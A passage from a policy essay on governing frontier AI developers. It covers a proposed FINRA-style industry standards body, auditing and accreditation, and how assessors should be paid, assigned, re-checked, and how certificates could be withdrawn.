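Three of the signatories are planning a more permanent arrangement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). The Trump administration was considering an independent body of this kind that month (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

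Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to name the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The proposed certifier is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. But federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. A certifier without this government backing would be closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, because a developer that disliked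 its findings could leave.

There is a good case for letting developers take part, because their engineers understand the incidents and they can revise technical standards faster than a legislature can. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House, which could become a political tool. This argument supports independence from politicians, but it does not justify leaving the companies in charge.

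In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, a commentary for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's history shows that even public oversight is not always enough. A committee that reviewed its inspections in 2009 found that FINRA staff had missed chances to investigate the financier Allen Stanford's fraud, despite several warnings.

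Insurance could give the members more reason to be strict. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own an insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. As with the nuclear operators' mutual, a lenient review could cost the reviewers money. Dattani co-founded the company behind the AIUC-1 standard.

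The government may also gain records that help to check the industry's work. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan reports that one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If the government let a certifier compare those warnings with a company's incident log, the certifier could spot incidents that the company had reported in only one place.

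### Auditing developers and accrediting auditors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is trying to work out what a serious audit of a frontier developer would involve. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026. It aims to develop audit standards and encourage their use, not to sell audits.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company as well as its models, with secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

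Published levels would partly answer Desai's objection, because customers could see how thorough an audit had been. They would also be useful for a sharing certificate. A short audit of one model can't support the claim that a company reports its incidents fully, so the certifier should require a level that includes access to raw logs throughout the year. The highest level would need tools that auditors do not yet have. Even the lower levels require access that the accord does not currently oblige any developer to grant.

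Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They suggest standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and forms of payment that make auditors less dependent on the developer. These ideas fit the Gujarat results well, but nobody has tested them in AI.

An accreditation body checks a certifier's competence by reviewing its staff and procedures and watching some of its audits, and can suspend its approval. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The more general ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certifier that has advised on a management system to wait at least two years before certifying it.

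Requiring accreditation would exclude the most obvious conflicts and unqualified firms. But an accredited certifier may still collect its fee from the company it assesses, and the accreditation body collects fees from the certifier, which can create the same problem one level up. The European Union limits this second problem by having each country appoint a single national accreditation body, which must not seek a profit or compete with the certifiers it oversees. A certifier there cannot switch to a more lenient accreditor in the same country.

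### Who should pay, assign, re-check and withdraw

The evidence is strongest on how assessors are paid and assigned. Companies that want the certificate should pay into a common fund, with contributions based on revenue. The fund should pay assessors a fixed fee that covers a thorough audit, so that they earn the same whether their report is harsh or favorable.

The scheme should draw each assessor at random from an accredited list, leaving out firms with recent ties to the company. A company could object to an assessor over a particular conflict of interest, but it should not choose the replacement. The scheme should also change assessors every year or two, given what Short and colleagues found about repeat visits. However, few people are yet qualified to do this work, and new assessors need time to learn a company's systems. The scheme could help them by keeping one member of the old team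 for their first visit.

Companies could accept these rules as a condition of applying, so no law is needed. But the rules could fail if a rival certifier let companies choose their own assessors. An accreditation body could prevent this by imposing the same rules on every certifier, and governments could help by recognising only certificates issued under those rules.

Someone who works for neither the certifier nor the developers should re-check the audits. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute might have the skills, though a government that buys or promotes AI has its own interests. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so re-checking one whole audit in five would cover about one company a year. Repeating a fifth of the work in every audit would be better. If an assessor had wrongly dismissed ten alerts, the re-checker would have about an 89% chance of examining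 at least one of them.

Assessors could earn a bonus when their findings match those of a repeat assessment, as in Gujarat. They should not earn one for each problem they find, because that would encourage them to exaggerate.

The power to withdraw a certificate should belong to a panel with no current employees of certified companies. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that more polluting companies tended to join programmes that had no explicit way to punish members, such as expulsion. The comparison is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because it covers only four programmes, but it is consistent with what happened at Responsible Care.

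The scheme also needs to be able to afford the panel's decisions to withdraw certificates. If six companies contribute equally to the fund, withdrawing one certificate costs the scheme a sixth of its income. Where contributions are unequal, a large developer may pay much more than that. The scheme could collect three years' contributions in advance and keep them if a company leaves or loses its certificate. It should also publish how many applications it refuses and how many certificates it suspends or withdraws each year, so that outsiders can check whether the panel uses its powers.
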